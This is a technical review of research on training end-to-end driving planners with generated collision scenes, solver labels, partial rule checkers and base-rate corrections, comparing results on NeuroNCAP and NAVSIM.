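The group mixed the fifty scenes with ordinary nuScenes data and retrained only the planning head. They compared these scenes with sets of fifty made in other ways, using the same renderer and training procedure. The table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs except in the first row.

| Training scenes | Label | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
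|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Test car displaced from its recorded path | Human-driven recovery path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Near misses not aimed at any planner | Recorded path | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | Path from a learned driving model, refined by search | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | Always brake | not tested | 33.1% |
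| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | Solved escape | not tested | 30.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | Solved escape | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on this planner | Solved escape | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Most of the improvement came in side collisions, where the score rose by about 1.5 points out of 5 for both planners. Scores for frontal collisions rose less. SparseDrive's went from 3.69 to 4.01, and was higher still with the scripted cars (4.13) and the near misses (4.28). Ordinary driving got only slightly worse, with the average distance between the planned and recorded positions rising from 0.609 m to 0.668 m for SparseDrive and from 0.574 m to 0.580 m for DiffusionDrive.

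The three rows with scripted cars differ only in the label, so they separate its effect from that of the choice of danger. DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 34.3% with the learned model's path, 33.1% with "always brake" and 30.8% with the solved escape. The results with the learned model's path varied by about 1.5 points either way between training runs, so the 2.3-point gap between braking and the solver is not decisive. Replacing the scripted cars with attacks aimed at DiffusionDrive, while keeping the solver, lowered the rate by a further 11.6 points. The choice of danger mattered more here than the precision of the label. However, all three labels at least respond to the threat, so these results don't show that any label would work.

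Seyam and colleagues say "always brake" did well because the scenes were simple, with one attacker and no cross traffic, so stopping usually worked. Braking is also common in real emergencies. Stoler and colleagues labelled the behaviour of 385 road users in about 144 crash videos. They judged 142 cases of braking safe, along with 86 swerves, five cases of speeding up and one of reversing. They judged 20 swerves and 14 cases of braking unsafe, so swerving was also riskier.

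Each planner gained most from attacks on itself, but the difference was much larger for DiffusionDrive. It improved by 18.3 points with its own scenes and only 6.7 with SparseDrive's, while SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points with its own scenes and 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's. DiffusionDrive did no better with attacks aimed at SparseDrive than with scripted cars and the same kind of label. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the surrogate captures failures specific to each planner. Some of the effect may instead come from the mix of dangers, since DiffusionDrive's set had more cut-ins. A scripted set with the same share of cut-ins would help separate the two explanations.

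### CriticalScenes: a threat for any planner

Researchers at Delft University of Technology produced the scenes in *CriticalScenes* without reference to any particular planner. They started from 53 recorded nuScenes drives and worked as follows:

1. Reconstruct the drive with Gaussian splatting.
2. Choose a conflict point on the recorded car's path, 5 to 15 seconds ahead, and a place from which another vehicle could reach it. Leave out approaches from behind.
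3. Pick a vehicle from the recording that the cameras saw from suitable angles, so that it will look right in its new position.
4. Compute the vehicle's path with Hybrid A*, a route search that respects how cars steer, and time it to reach the conflict point with the recorded car. If no moving path works, use a stationary vehicle.
5. Compute a safe response. This is either a swerve that starts about 25 m before the conflict and later rejoins the route, or braking along the recorded route. If the threat is moving head-on and no swerve is possible, reject the scene.
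6. Render the cameras' views from the safe path, repair flaws in the images with a generative model, and check the result.

The scenarios are designed so that a car that keeps to the recorded path will hit the threat. The computed response therefore always differs from what the recorded driver did.

The researchers selected 259 of the 979 feasible threats for variety. They accepted 188 of these after checking the geometry, confirming that a detector could find the inserted vehicle, and inspecting the images. The detection check guards against labels that depend on an invisible vehicle, but it presumably also removes some threats that are dangerous because they are hard to see. Each accepted scene took about 19.5 minutes of processing, including its share of the reconstruction, compared with about two hours of graphics-processor time in the Stuttgart study.

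They trained UniAD and SparseDrive on the same 100 scenes, mixed with ordinary driving, and set aside 20 scenes from other drives for testing. The training scenes were 25 crossing threats, 39 head-on threats where the response was to swerve, and 36 where it was to brake. Since the method never selects braking for a moving head-on threat, the last group presumably contains stationary vehicles.

SparseDrive needed a further change. It builds its plans from template paths, six for each of the instructions left, straight and right. The researchers grouped the computed escapes by shape and added three new templates per instruction, for a total of 27. These are the collision rates on NeuroNCAP:

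| Planner | Frontal | Stationary | Side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, trained on the scenes | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, new templates only | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, new templates and training | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

The new templates alone made SparseDrive worse, so the improvement required training. The final figure may somewhat overstate that improvement. SparseDrive's closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five passes through the training data and then declined, and the researchers report results for the version at the peak. NeuroNCAP is the only closed-loop test in the paper, and if they used it to choose that version, they partly fitted the result to the test. Training also made SparseDrive's ordinary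 driving less like the recordings, raising its average error three seconds ahead on nuScenes from 0.95 m to 1.62 m.

### Why smaller errors did not mean fewer collisions

An open-loop test gives the planner a recorded or generated scene and compares its path with a reference path. The planner's choice does not affect its next input. On the 20 test scenes, UniAD's average open-loop error three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 m to 1.99 m, and the share of its planned paths that hit something fell from 9.64% to 3.63%, but its closed-loop collision rate barely changed. SparseDrive's open-loop error on the same scenes rose from 1.97 m to 2.39 m, while its closed-loop collision rate fell by almost half.

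The Delft researchers hypothesize, but have not tested, that the new templates gave SparseDrive ready-made evasive paths, while UniAD had to learn them entirely by adjusting its existing network. Training SparseDrive on the scenes with its original 18 templates would test this. There is a hint of the answer in the Stuttgart study, where SparseDrive improved from 28.0% to 12.2%, apparently without extra templates.

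Much of UniAD's open-loop gain may come from adapting to the generated clips rather than learning to avoid collisions. Before training, its error was strangely large, at 7.18 m after only one second compared with 0.63 m for SparseDrive. After training, its errors were almost identical to those of SparseDrive before training.

The camera's viewpoint may matter too. The training clips show the scene from the safe path, so in many frames the car is already swerving or braking, and a planner can match the label by continuing the manoeuvre. In a closed-loop test, the planner has to begin the manoeuvre itself. This might affect UniAD more, because it receives the car's measured motion as an input, while SparseDrive estimates that motion (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *SparseDrive*).

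UniAD also normally runs an optimiser on the network's path to push the planned positions away from obstacles. Ljungbergh and colleagues measured a collision rate of 68.7% with this step and 88.6% without it. The Delft starting figure of 66.7% and its breakdown by collision type closely match the results with the optimiser. If the optimiser was running, the car did not follow exactly the path the network had learned. Ljungbergh and colleagues found that the optimiser sometimes steers the car into an obstacle because it moves each position separately.

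Seyam and colleagues found a similar mismatch with Challenger, an open-loop test in which another vehicle passes close to the recorded car. The test measures error against the recorded path, which does not react to the other vehicle, so moving 3 m aside for safety counts as a 3 m error. DiffusionDrive got its best Challenger results after training on the near misses labelled with recorded paths, although that training left its closed-loop collision rate at 38.8%. In the comparison of labels on scripted cars, the learned model's path gave the best Challenger results and the worst closed-loop results.

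*NAVSIM*, a paper on a driving benchmark, likewise states that open-loop results do not reflect closed-loop performance. This is a problem for solver labels because an open-loop test mainly measures whether the planner reproduces the solver's path. A planner that brakes where the solver swerved scores poorly, even if both responses are safe.

### Three starting points for one planner

Before training, SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of NeuroNCAP cases in Stuttgart and 52.7% in Delft. After the Delft training, its rate was 28.2%, about the same as the earlier Stuttgart rate. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports a collision rate of 93.9% for the published version of SparseDrive, and *ImagiDrive* (2025) breaks this figure down by type of collision. DiffusionDrive's starting rate also varies, and *PrismAD* (2026) reports 51.9% for the published version.

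| Untrained planner | Source | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Seyam and colleagues | at most 6.5% | at least 26% | at least 32% | 28.0% |
| SparseDrive | *CriticalScenes* | 56.3% | 69.0% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive | *ImagiDrive* | 93.4% | 98.4% | 90.0% | 93.9% |
| DiffusionDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 6.8% | 57.0% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | *PrismAD* | 32.4% | 71.6% | 51.6% | 51.9% |

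The limits in the first row follow from the scores. A collision lowers a scene's score by at least 1 of the 5 points, so an average of 4.935 in stationary scenes means at most 6.5% of them ended in a collision. A collision can lower the score by at most 5 points, which gives the lower limits for the other two types.

The planner appears to be the same, since SparseDrive's average error on ordinary nuScenes driving is 0.61 m in the Stuttgart study, the Delft study and *Bridging Past and Future*. The averaging method doesn't explain the gap either, because both studies weight the three collision types equally. The remaining explanation is how each group ran the closed-loop test.

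The disagreement most likely comes from a step that runs after the network has produced its paths. Sun and colleagues built SparseDrive to propose several paths, set the score of any path it predicts will end in a collision to zero, and choose the highest-scoring path that remains. Seyam and colleagues left each planner's own procedure unchanged, which should include this step. A test that omitted it would produce more collisions, probably most noticeably with stationary vehicles, whose future positions are easy to predict. UniAD's optimiser has a similar effect. It cuts stationary collisions from 87.8% to 34.8%, but side collisions only from 79.6% to 78.8%. The largest disagreement between Stuttgart and Delft is also in stationary scenes. But none of the papers confirms this explanation, and it does not obviously account for the intermediate Delft figure.

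Each study used the same setup before and after training, so its own comparison still holds. But the proportional reductions for SparseDrive, 56% in Stuttgart and 46.5% in Delft, do not show which method is better. If only one group ran the collision check, the two groups were in effect testing different planners.

### What the solvers assume

Both solvers deal with a much simpler world than a driver does:

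- There is one threat. Other traffic may be present, but nothing else is on a collision course.
- The threat does not react. In the Stuttgart study the attack search allows for the test car's likely movements, but the attacker's path is fixed by the time the solver looks for an escape. A real oncoming driver might swerve too, possibly to the same side.
- The threat is a vehicle, never a pedestrian or a cyclist.
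- The test car follows a simplified model of motion. The Delft researchers note that their solver does not fully model vehicle dynamics, passenger comfort or human driving style.

NeuroNCAP shares most of these simplifications. Its threat follows a set path, it has no pedestrians, and its model of the car ignores friction. It also removes every other moving vehicle from the scene, so a planner that had learned to swerve without checking the next lane could still score well. The Stuttgart solver, by contrast, rejects escapes that would hit a car in the next lane.

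More realistic attackers are possible. Stoler and colleagues describe generators whose attackers range from cars on fixed paths to cars that respond to the test car. They also complain that generated attackers are often too aggressive to be realistic. Labelling is harder when the attacker reacts, because the solver can no longer treat the attacker's path as given. The solver would need a model of how the attacker responds to each possible escape, and the label would only be as good as that model.

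### Several good escapes, one label

Suppose a car has stopped in the middle of a wide road and the test car can pass it about 3 m to the left or right. The solver chooses the side with slightly more clearance. If the stopped car were a few centimetres closer to that side, the solver would choose the other, so two nearly identical images would have opposite labels.

A planner that produces a single path and trains on squared error will compromise. If half the labels are +3 and half are −3, the average penalty for choosing position y is

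½(y − 3)² + ½(y + 3)² = y² + 9

which is smallest at y = 0, straight into the stopped car. Both answers were safe, but their average is a collision.

SparseDrive avoids some of this by proposing several paths. Training moves only the proposal closest to the label towards it, so one proposal can specialise in passing on the left and another on the right. Sun and colleagues say earlier planners produce only a single path, which could be another reason why UniAD gained so little from a mixture of swerving and braking labels. However, SparseDrive also learns to rank its proposals, and with one label per scene, it will learn to favour the labelled side even if the other is just as safe.

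The Stuttgart solver already finds several distinct escapes per scene, including braking, swerving, holding speed and accelerating past the attacker. Seyam and colleagues used only the one with the most clearance and left training on several to future work. A simple way to do that would be to measure the planner's error against the nearest acceptable escape. In the example, the penalty would be the smaller of (y − 3)² and (y + 3)², which is zero at y = 3 and y = −3 and, between those points, largest at y = 0. Another option is to reward any path that passes a safety check, so nobody has to choose a single right answer.

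## What a partial checker can teach

With the car stopped in the middle of a wide road, a collision check accepts passing it on the left, passing it on the right and stopping short of it. The check accepts or rejects each path but, unlike the Stuttgart and Delft solvers, doesn't choose which one to drive. Developers who have only the checks can still train a model on these results, but how much it learns depends on what the checks leave out.

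### Necessary conditions, abstentions and scores

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and the difficulty of building one is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collects 694 publications on the subject and related areas, and notes that researchers have paid much less attention to the oracle problem than to generating test inputs.

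An oracle is a partial function from test runs to true or false, where "partial" means that it may neither accept nor reject some runs. A probabilistic oracle instead gives a number between 0 and 1. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle produces false passes. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete oracle produces false alarms. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

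Avoiding collisions is necessary but not sufficient for a path to be correct, because a path without collisions may still run a red light. A traffic-light rule gives no result on a road without traffic lights. A measure such as distance covered gives a score, and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

Training software has to distinguish between a checker abstaining and a path passing. The NAVSIM benchmark gives a path no label for a rule that does not apply in the scene. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave these missing labels out of the training error, so they have no effect on the model. Counting them as passes would teach the model that nearly every path obeys traffic lights.

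Even necessary conditions are rarely exact. In Foretellix's *Checking probabilistic components* (2016), Hollander observes that almost every driving rule has exceptions. For example, a car should stay off the pavement unless it must go there to avoid hitting somebody. According to *MomADv2* (2026), the second version of NAVSIM uses a shortcut for such cases and ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This removes some false alarms, but it also ignores violations that copy a mistake by the driver.

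Other requirements limit how often something happens. Hollander's example is a car that drifts across the line between two lanes going the same way. Once every hundred miles may be acceptable, but if the rate is ten times higher on hilly roads with the sun ahead, an engineer should look into it. A developer can't use this kind of requirement to label a single path, because one drift is not an error. The developer could subtract a small penalty from the reward each time the car drifts, but would have to guess the size of the penalty. Also, the limit is meant for ordinary driving, while a verification environment deliberately produces unusual situations. Hollander knew of no way to convert a failure rate from such tests into a rate on real roads.

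Foretellix's *Using program induction for verification* (2017) gives only one nearly black-and-white rule for overtaking, which is not to hit the other car. It treats whether the car took undue risks or was too timid as a "gray area", and proposes shrinking that area gradually by looking for patterns in many random runs and writing new rules for them. Until somebody writes a rule about timidity, the checker can't teach a model anything about it.

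### Keeping the answers that pass

The simplest way to turn verdicts into labels is to generate many candidate answers, discard the ones that fail and train on the rest. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) does this for driving. It scores 8,192 typical paths in every training scene with the NAVSIM rules, and the high-scoring paths replace the single human path as targets for the planner. A scene can then have several right answers, so the planner doesn't learn to average a left swerve with a right one. Without these targets, the planner's proposals converged on nearly the same path.

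The quality of the surviving labels depends on the candidates as well as on the checker. Suppose that a share a of the candidates is right. The checker rejects a share r of the right ones, which are false alarms, and accepts a share p of the wrong ones, which are false passes. The right candidates that survive make up a(1 − r) of the original set, and the wrong ones that survive make up (1 − a)p. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

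a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)p]

Suppose r = 10% and p = 5%, figures invented for illustration. If 80% of 2,000 candidates are right, the checker accepts 1,440 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so about 99% of the accepted answers are right. If only 5% of the candidates are right, it accepts 90 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so about 49% of the accepted answers are right. Filtering is therefore least reliable where the model is weakest, which is often on rare cases.

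The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by (1 − r)/p, which is 18 in this example. Odds of 4 to 1 become 72 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 18 to 19. To reach 99% from a starting share of 5%, the checker would need a false-pass rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of the rate in this example.

A partial checker may have a far higher false-pass rate than 5%, because it accepts any answer that is wrong for a reason it does not test. If half of the wrong paths avoid a collision but leave the road or run a red light, a checker that tests only for collisions has p = 50%. With a = 5% and r = 10%, only about 9% of the accepted paths would be right.

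Software testers can estimate how much a partial oracle misses by mutation analysis, which makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many of them the tests detect. *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles* (Just and Schweiggert, 2011) uses this method to measure the effectiveness of partial oracles on a JPEG 2000 image encoder. A developer could similarly run a driving check on paths that experts have marked as bad and count how many pass. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how well the bad paths were selected.

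Filtering can also remove the hardest scenes from training. If a model produces eight candidates for a scene, and each independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are wrong is 66%. The scene then adds no right answer to the training data, and may add a wrong one. *Drive-JEPA* has less of this problem because its fixed set of paths does not depend on the planner's skill, although a scene with one narrow escape will still have few good paths among the 8,192.

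### Combining checkers that abstain

A developer with many weak checks can combine their verdicts instead of requiring a candidate to pass every check. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for doing this with yes-or-no labels, in which the developer writes labelling functions that each return 1, −1, or 0 if they abstain. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes software based on the method. One of its example functions takes a sentence that mentions a chemical and a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two, the function returns true when the chemical comes first and false when the disease does, and it abstains if the word doesn't appear there.

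Nobody supplies the right answers, so the software has to estimate each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree. A small case shows that this is possible. Suppose that three functions always vote and make independent errors. For a function with accuracy α, let c = 2α − 1, so that c is 1 for a perfect function and 0 for a coin toss. For functions 1 and 2, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals c₁c₂. Say functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

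c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

If the first function is better than chance, c₁ is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%, and the other two functions have accuracies of 80% and 70%. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues use a more general calculation that allows for abstentions and finds the accuracies and voting rates that make the observed votes most likely.

The accuracies determine how much each vote counts. Suppose the 80% and 70% functions call a path acceptable and the 90% function calls it unacceptable. A simple majority would accept the path. The weighted odds are (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9), or about 1.04 to 1, which gives a 51% probability that the path is acceptable. The model then trains on that probability instead of a yes. But this calculation assumes, as the basic model does, that good and bad cases are equally common. If only 5% of the candidates were acceptable, the same votes would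 give a probability of about 5%.

Independence is the more dangerous assumption. *Snorkel* gives an example with ten functions, five of which always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence rates the identical five at 100% and the good five at 50%. This happens because independent functions could always agree only if they were all perfect or all perfectly wrong, so the model takes the identical votes as evidence of perfect accuracy.

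Driving checks would often break the assumption that errors are independent. Collision, time-to-collision and stopping-distance checks may all use the same simulated positions, so one wrong position would affect all three. Snorkel can search for functions with correlated votes and allow for the correlation. The search took 15 seconds for 100 functions and 10,000 examples. But if every function shares an error, Snorkel has no independent evidence to reveal it.

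A collision check fits the basic model badly for another reason. The model gives each function a single accuracy for both kinds of vote, whereas a collision check is usually right when it rejects a path and often wrong when it accepts one. A developer could make the check abstain instead of accepting, but this would violate the model's assumption that a function is as likely to vote on good cases as on bad ones.

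The results so far come from text and medical images. On average, Snorkel came within 3.6% of the performance of models that learned from large hand-labelled sets. Estimating the accuracies of the labelling functions helps mainly when the functions disagree. It made labels 7.0 percentage points more accurate on a radiology task with 2.3 votes per example, but only 0.1 points more accurate on the Chem task, which had 1.2 votes per example.

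A trained model may also be right where every check abstains. None of the 33 functions for the chemical task voted on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", yet the network correctly classified it as a case of a chemical causing a disease. This ability would be valuable for dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. But this is one example, and the 2016 theorem on the method's accuracy does not explain it. The theorem assumes that, once the votes are known, the input's features add no information about the right label. Under that assumption, the features could not help a model label inputs on which every function abstains. Any success there has to come from patterns that the theorem assumes do not exist, so a developer would need to test it separately.

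### Predicting the verdicts

Filtering throws away the rejected candidates, although they show what to avoid. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, use all of them:

1. Sample 700,000 four-second paths from recorded driving and group them into 8,192 typical ones.
2. In every training scene, simulate each typical path using the true positions of all objects, and save its score on each rule.
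3. Train a network to predict these scores from camera images and lidar, with a separate output for each rule.
4. In use, predict the scores of all the typical paths, combine them and choose the best path.

Another output predicts how closely each path resembles the human driver's. The checker needs the true positions only in step 2. If identical images come with different verdicts, as in the example of the pedestrian behind the van, the network learns what share of those verdicts in the training data are passes.

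Both the training scores and the test come from NAVSIM. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes how its software steers a simple model of a car along the planned path for four seconds while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. In the version that *Hydra-MDP* used, the overall score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time-to-collision, and C for comfort. EP is progress along the route relative to a rule-based planner in the same scene. Each lies between 0 and 1, and a zero for NC or DAC makes the whole score zero.

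A network that only imitated human paths scored 80.9 out of 100. Learning the separate rules as well raised this to 83.0, but learning the overall score as a single number gave only 80.2, less than imitation alone. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to the irregular distribution of the overall score. Separate outputs also preserve the reason for a failure, which is lost in an overall score of zero. Adjusting the weights and adding progress to the training targets raised the result to 86.5, and combining three models with larger image networks raised it to 91.0.

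Later work added rules and candidates. *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) added traffic lights, lane keeping and a broader measure of comfort, because the earlier rules missed some unsafe behaviour. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) combines 1,024 routes with 256 speed profiles to get 262,144 candidates, then narrows them to 400 for detailed scoring. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) keeps the usual 8,192 candidates and adds three paths that the planner proposes, which its network can score like any others.

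Extra candidate paths help little if they are all clearly safe or clearly bad. A few centimetres can separate a pass from a collision. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that good planners seldom propose paths near that boundary, so the researchers create some by shifting the human driver's path sideways towards the edge of the road or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. For the forward shift, the software searches for the smallest displacement that leaves a 0.5 m gap, which gives a near miss, and for the displacements that produce collisions with overlaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 m.

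They then trained a separate scoring network to choose among the paths DiffusionDrive proposed, without changing DiffusionDrive itself. DiffusionDrive's score on the second version of NAVSIM rose from 88.3 to 90.1. Of that 1.8-point gain, 1.4 points came from adding the scoring network and only 0.4 from the extra paths.

These planners train on the same rules that NAVSIM uses to test them. A higher score is good evidence that a network can predict the checker's results in new scenes, but it is no evidence about anything the rules omit. High scores on ordinary scenes also may not carry over to difficult ones. *TerraTransfer++* (2026), a planner that learns without human paths, scores 95.5 on NAVSIM's ordinary test and 59.4 on its hard set, though the hard set also uses stricter rules.

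### Verdicts as rewards

*World Engine* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a planner on rare dangers, with a reward computed from the checker's verdicts. The planner first learned to imitate human driving. When it was run on its training scenes, its path led to a collision or off the road in 5,340 of them. *World Engine* rebuilt these scenes with Gaussian splatting and used a generative model to vary how the surrounding traffic behaved. The planner then drove through them in closed loop.

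The reward covers collisions, staying on the road, time-to-collision, progress and comfort. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × (departure from the original planner)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the departure is a statistical distance between the two planners' choices. The penalty protects ordinary driving skills that the rare scenes do not exercise. For the same reason, the researchers mixed the generated scenes with recorded driving.

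The test ran the planner in closed loop on rare scenes from separate recordings. A run counts as a success if the car drives for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The overall score is NAVSIM's.

| Further training | Success | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Imitation, recorded rare scenes | 74.5% | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| Reward, recorded common scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
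| Reward, recorded rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Reward, synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Reward, interactive rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Reward, interactive rare scenes with varied traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

On recorded rare scenes, the reward did not raise the success rate, so the improvement depended on the generated scenes. The study has no planner trained on the same generated scenes with solved escape paths as labels, so it can't show whether a planner learns more from a reward than from those labels.

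The researchers also tried the method on Huawei's driving system, which had initially been trained on about 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% across 643 rare cases, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% in another set of rare cases. Collisions with moving objects in ordinary scenes fell by 13.2%. *World Engine* reports only these relative reductions, not the number of collisions.

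In road tests of about 200 km in Shanghai, the retrained system needed no intervention and the original needed one. These tests used a real car rather than another simulator, but the sample is tiny. If the original averages one intervention per 200 km, it would still complete that distance without one about 37% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that their hand-written reward may miss some of what people want from a driver. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise treats reward design as a central open problem. Repeating the whole process for several rounds also tended to make the fairly small test planner unstable.

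### The car that never moves

A car that never moves passes every collision check, stays on the road, obeys traffic lights and gives a smooth ride, but it is useless as transport. This makes it a good test of what a set of checks can teach.

Filtering does badly on this test. Suppose that in 10 of 100 candidate paths the vehicle drives properly, in 30 it stays put for no reason, and in 60 it crashes. A collision check accepts the 40 paths without a crash, so three quarters of the accepted labels teach the model to stay put. Combining votes may not help either, since the collision, road-edge, traffic-light and comfort checks would all accept the paths where the vehicle stays put, and could outvote a single check on progress.

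The NAVSIM score does include progress. If a parked car gets zero for progress and full marks for everything else, it scores 7/12, or about 58 out of 100. The second version multiplies in two more rules, for driving direction and traffic lights, and Li, Zhang and colleagues give its weighted part as

(5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

where LK is lane keeping and HC and EC are measures of comfort. If the parked car gets full marks on all the new rules too, its score rises to 11/16, or about 69. The additional rules catch more kinds of bad driving, but they also make parking more attractive. These are best cases, because a car that starts at speed has to stop in time and may brake uncomfortably.

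*World Engine* shows a milder version of the problem in a trained planner. After training on synthetic replays, the planner's success rate rose from 73.7% to 87.2%, but its progress fell from 46.7 to 32.5. Judged by success alone, it nearly matched the full method, which reached 88.9%. Its overall score also rose slightly, because the formula deducts only about 6 points for a 14-point loss of progress. The full method made slightly more progress than the original planner, so its gain did not come from driving less far.

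Penalising a car whenever it stands still would also be wrong, because it should wait for a pedestrian who is crossing, and the braking rule sometimes requires it to stop. NAVSIM's comparison with a rule-based planner is meant to allow for this, since a path loses less for slow progress where the planner is also slow. But if the planner is needlessly slow, a car that is just as slow can still get full marks for progress.

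## How much danger to add, and which kinds

The mix of training scenes can also make a planner needlessly slow, even if every label is right, because a model learns how often things happen as well as what they look like. If a fifth of its training scenes are emergencies, it will expect emergencies far too often, but if only a few are, it may never learn to handle them.

### Correcting for the base rate

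Consider a model that reports the probability that a scene is dangerous. Let π be the share of dangerous scenes in real use and q their share in the training set. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after seeing an image are the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much likelier that image is in a dangerous scene than in a harmless one. Adding dangers to the training set changes the odds beforehand from π/(1−π) to q/(1−q), and ideally changes nothing else. A developer can therefore recover the real odds afterwards:

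true odds = model odds × [π/(1−π)] / [q/(1−q)]

If π = 0.1% and q = 20%, the correction divides the odds by about 250. A reported 50% becomes about 0.4%, and a reported 99% becomes 28%. The correction may matter little when the two classes are easy to tell apart, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out. For example, a reported 99.9999% stays above 99.9%. In the example of the pedestrian behind the van, the generator hid somebody behind half of the vans, and the formula corrects the reported 50% to the real probability of one in a thousand.

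*Shift Happens* (2021) gives a general version of this formula, which assumes that the classes change in frequency but each class still looks the same. So generated dangers have to look like real ones, and different kinds of danger have to appear in realistic proportions. If pedestrians stepping into the road make up half of the generated dangers but a hundredth of the real ones, the correction will be wrong even if every image is perfect.

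The correction can also do harm. Suppose all the added dangers are generated and the model can recognise generated images by some flaw in the graphics. It may then learn one base rate for generated images and another for real ones. Its probabilities for real images would already be suitable, and the correction would reduce a correct 50% to 0.4%.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested the correction on five tabular datasets. Liu added synthetic examples of the rare class, made by interpolating between existing ones, until the rare class made up half of the training set. The correction did not reduce the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which was 0.090 before and 0.096 after. On one dataset the gap grew from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu attributes this to interpolation changing what the rare class looks like, but did not test that directly. However,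 the type of model in this comparison had a gap of 0.082 even without synthetic examples, so most of the error did not come from the base rate.

Recalibration on real data worked better and reduced the gap to 0.026. This method compares the model's reported probabilities with what happened in examples kept out of training, and adjusts the probabilities to match. For driving, those examples must include real dangers, and at π = 0.1%, 100,000 recorded scenes would contain only about a hundred. Knowing the real base rate is not a substitute for these examples, because more than one adjustment can match the same base rate, as Tasche (2025) points out in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*.

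### Acting on a low probability

A 0.4% chance that a pedestrian will step out may still be a good reason to slow down. Let M be the cost of missing a danger and F the cost of reacting to nothing. Reacting is better on average if the probability of danger is above

F / (F + M)

If failing to react to a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as easing off unnecessarily, the threshold is 0.1%, so the car should ease off when the chance of a pedestrian is 0.4%. Braking hard unnecessarily is worse than easing off unnecessarily because the car behind may not stop in time. If failing to react is only 50 times as bad as braking hard unnecessarily, the threshold is about 2%, and the car should not brake hard at 0.4%.

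A developer who skips the correction and reacts whenever the model's output exceeds 50% is also choosing a threshold, perhaps without realising it. With the figures above, that rule reacts at a true probability of 0.4%, which is right only if a miss is about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a theorem for setting a threshold deliberately by changing the share of negative examples to suit the costs, but argues that changing the balance has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. Correcting the probability and then applying a threshold is also more flexible, because easing off and emergency braking can have separate thresholds without retraining.

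Without the correction, a classifier gets better at the class with extra examples, but its overall accuracy almost always falls, according to *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011).

### When the label is a path

A planner that outputs a single path gives no odds to correct. Whether this matters depends on whether the danger is visible. If a car is already pulling out, the right path is the same however often this happens. Extra examples then change only how much the planner's mistakes in such scenes count during training. The average training error is

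(1 − q) × error on ordinary scenes + q × error on dangerous scenes

so at q = 20%, dangerous scenes have a quarter of the weight of ordinary ones. At 0.1% they have about a thousandth.

The frequency does affect the path when the danger is uncertain. Suppose a car is waiting at a side road. The label is to move 2 m aside if the car is about to pull out and to carry straight on if it isn't, but the images look the same in both cases. A planner trained on squared error will learn the average of the two paths. If the car pulls out in one real case in a thousand, that average is 2 mm aside. If it pulls out in a fifth of the training cases, the planner will move 40 cm aside for every waiting car. A developer can't correct this afterwards from the path alone, because the path doesn't show how much of the movement came from the training mix. Planners that predict a checker's verdict on each path,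 as *Hydra-MDP* does, at least produce probabilities that a developer could correct.

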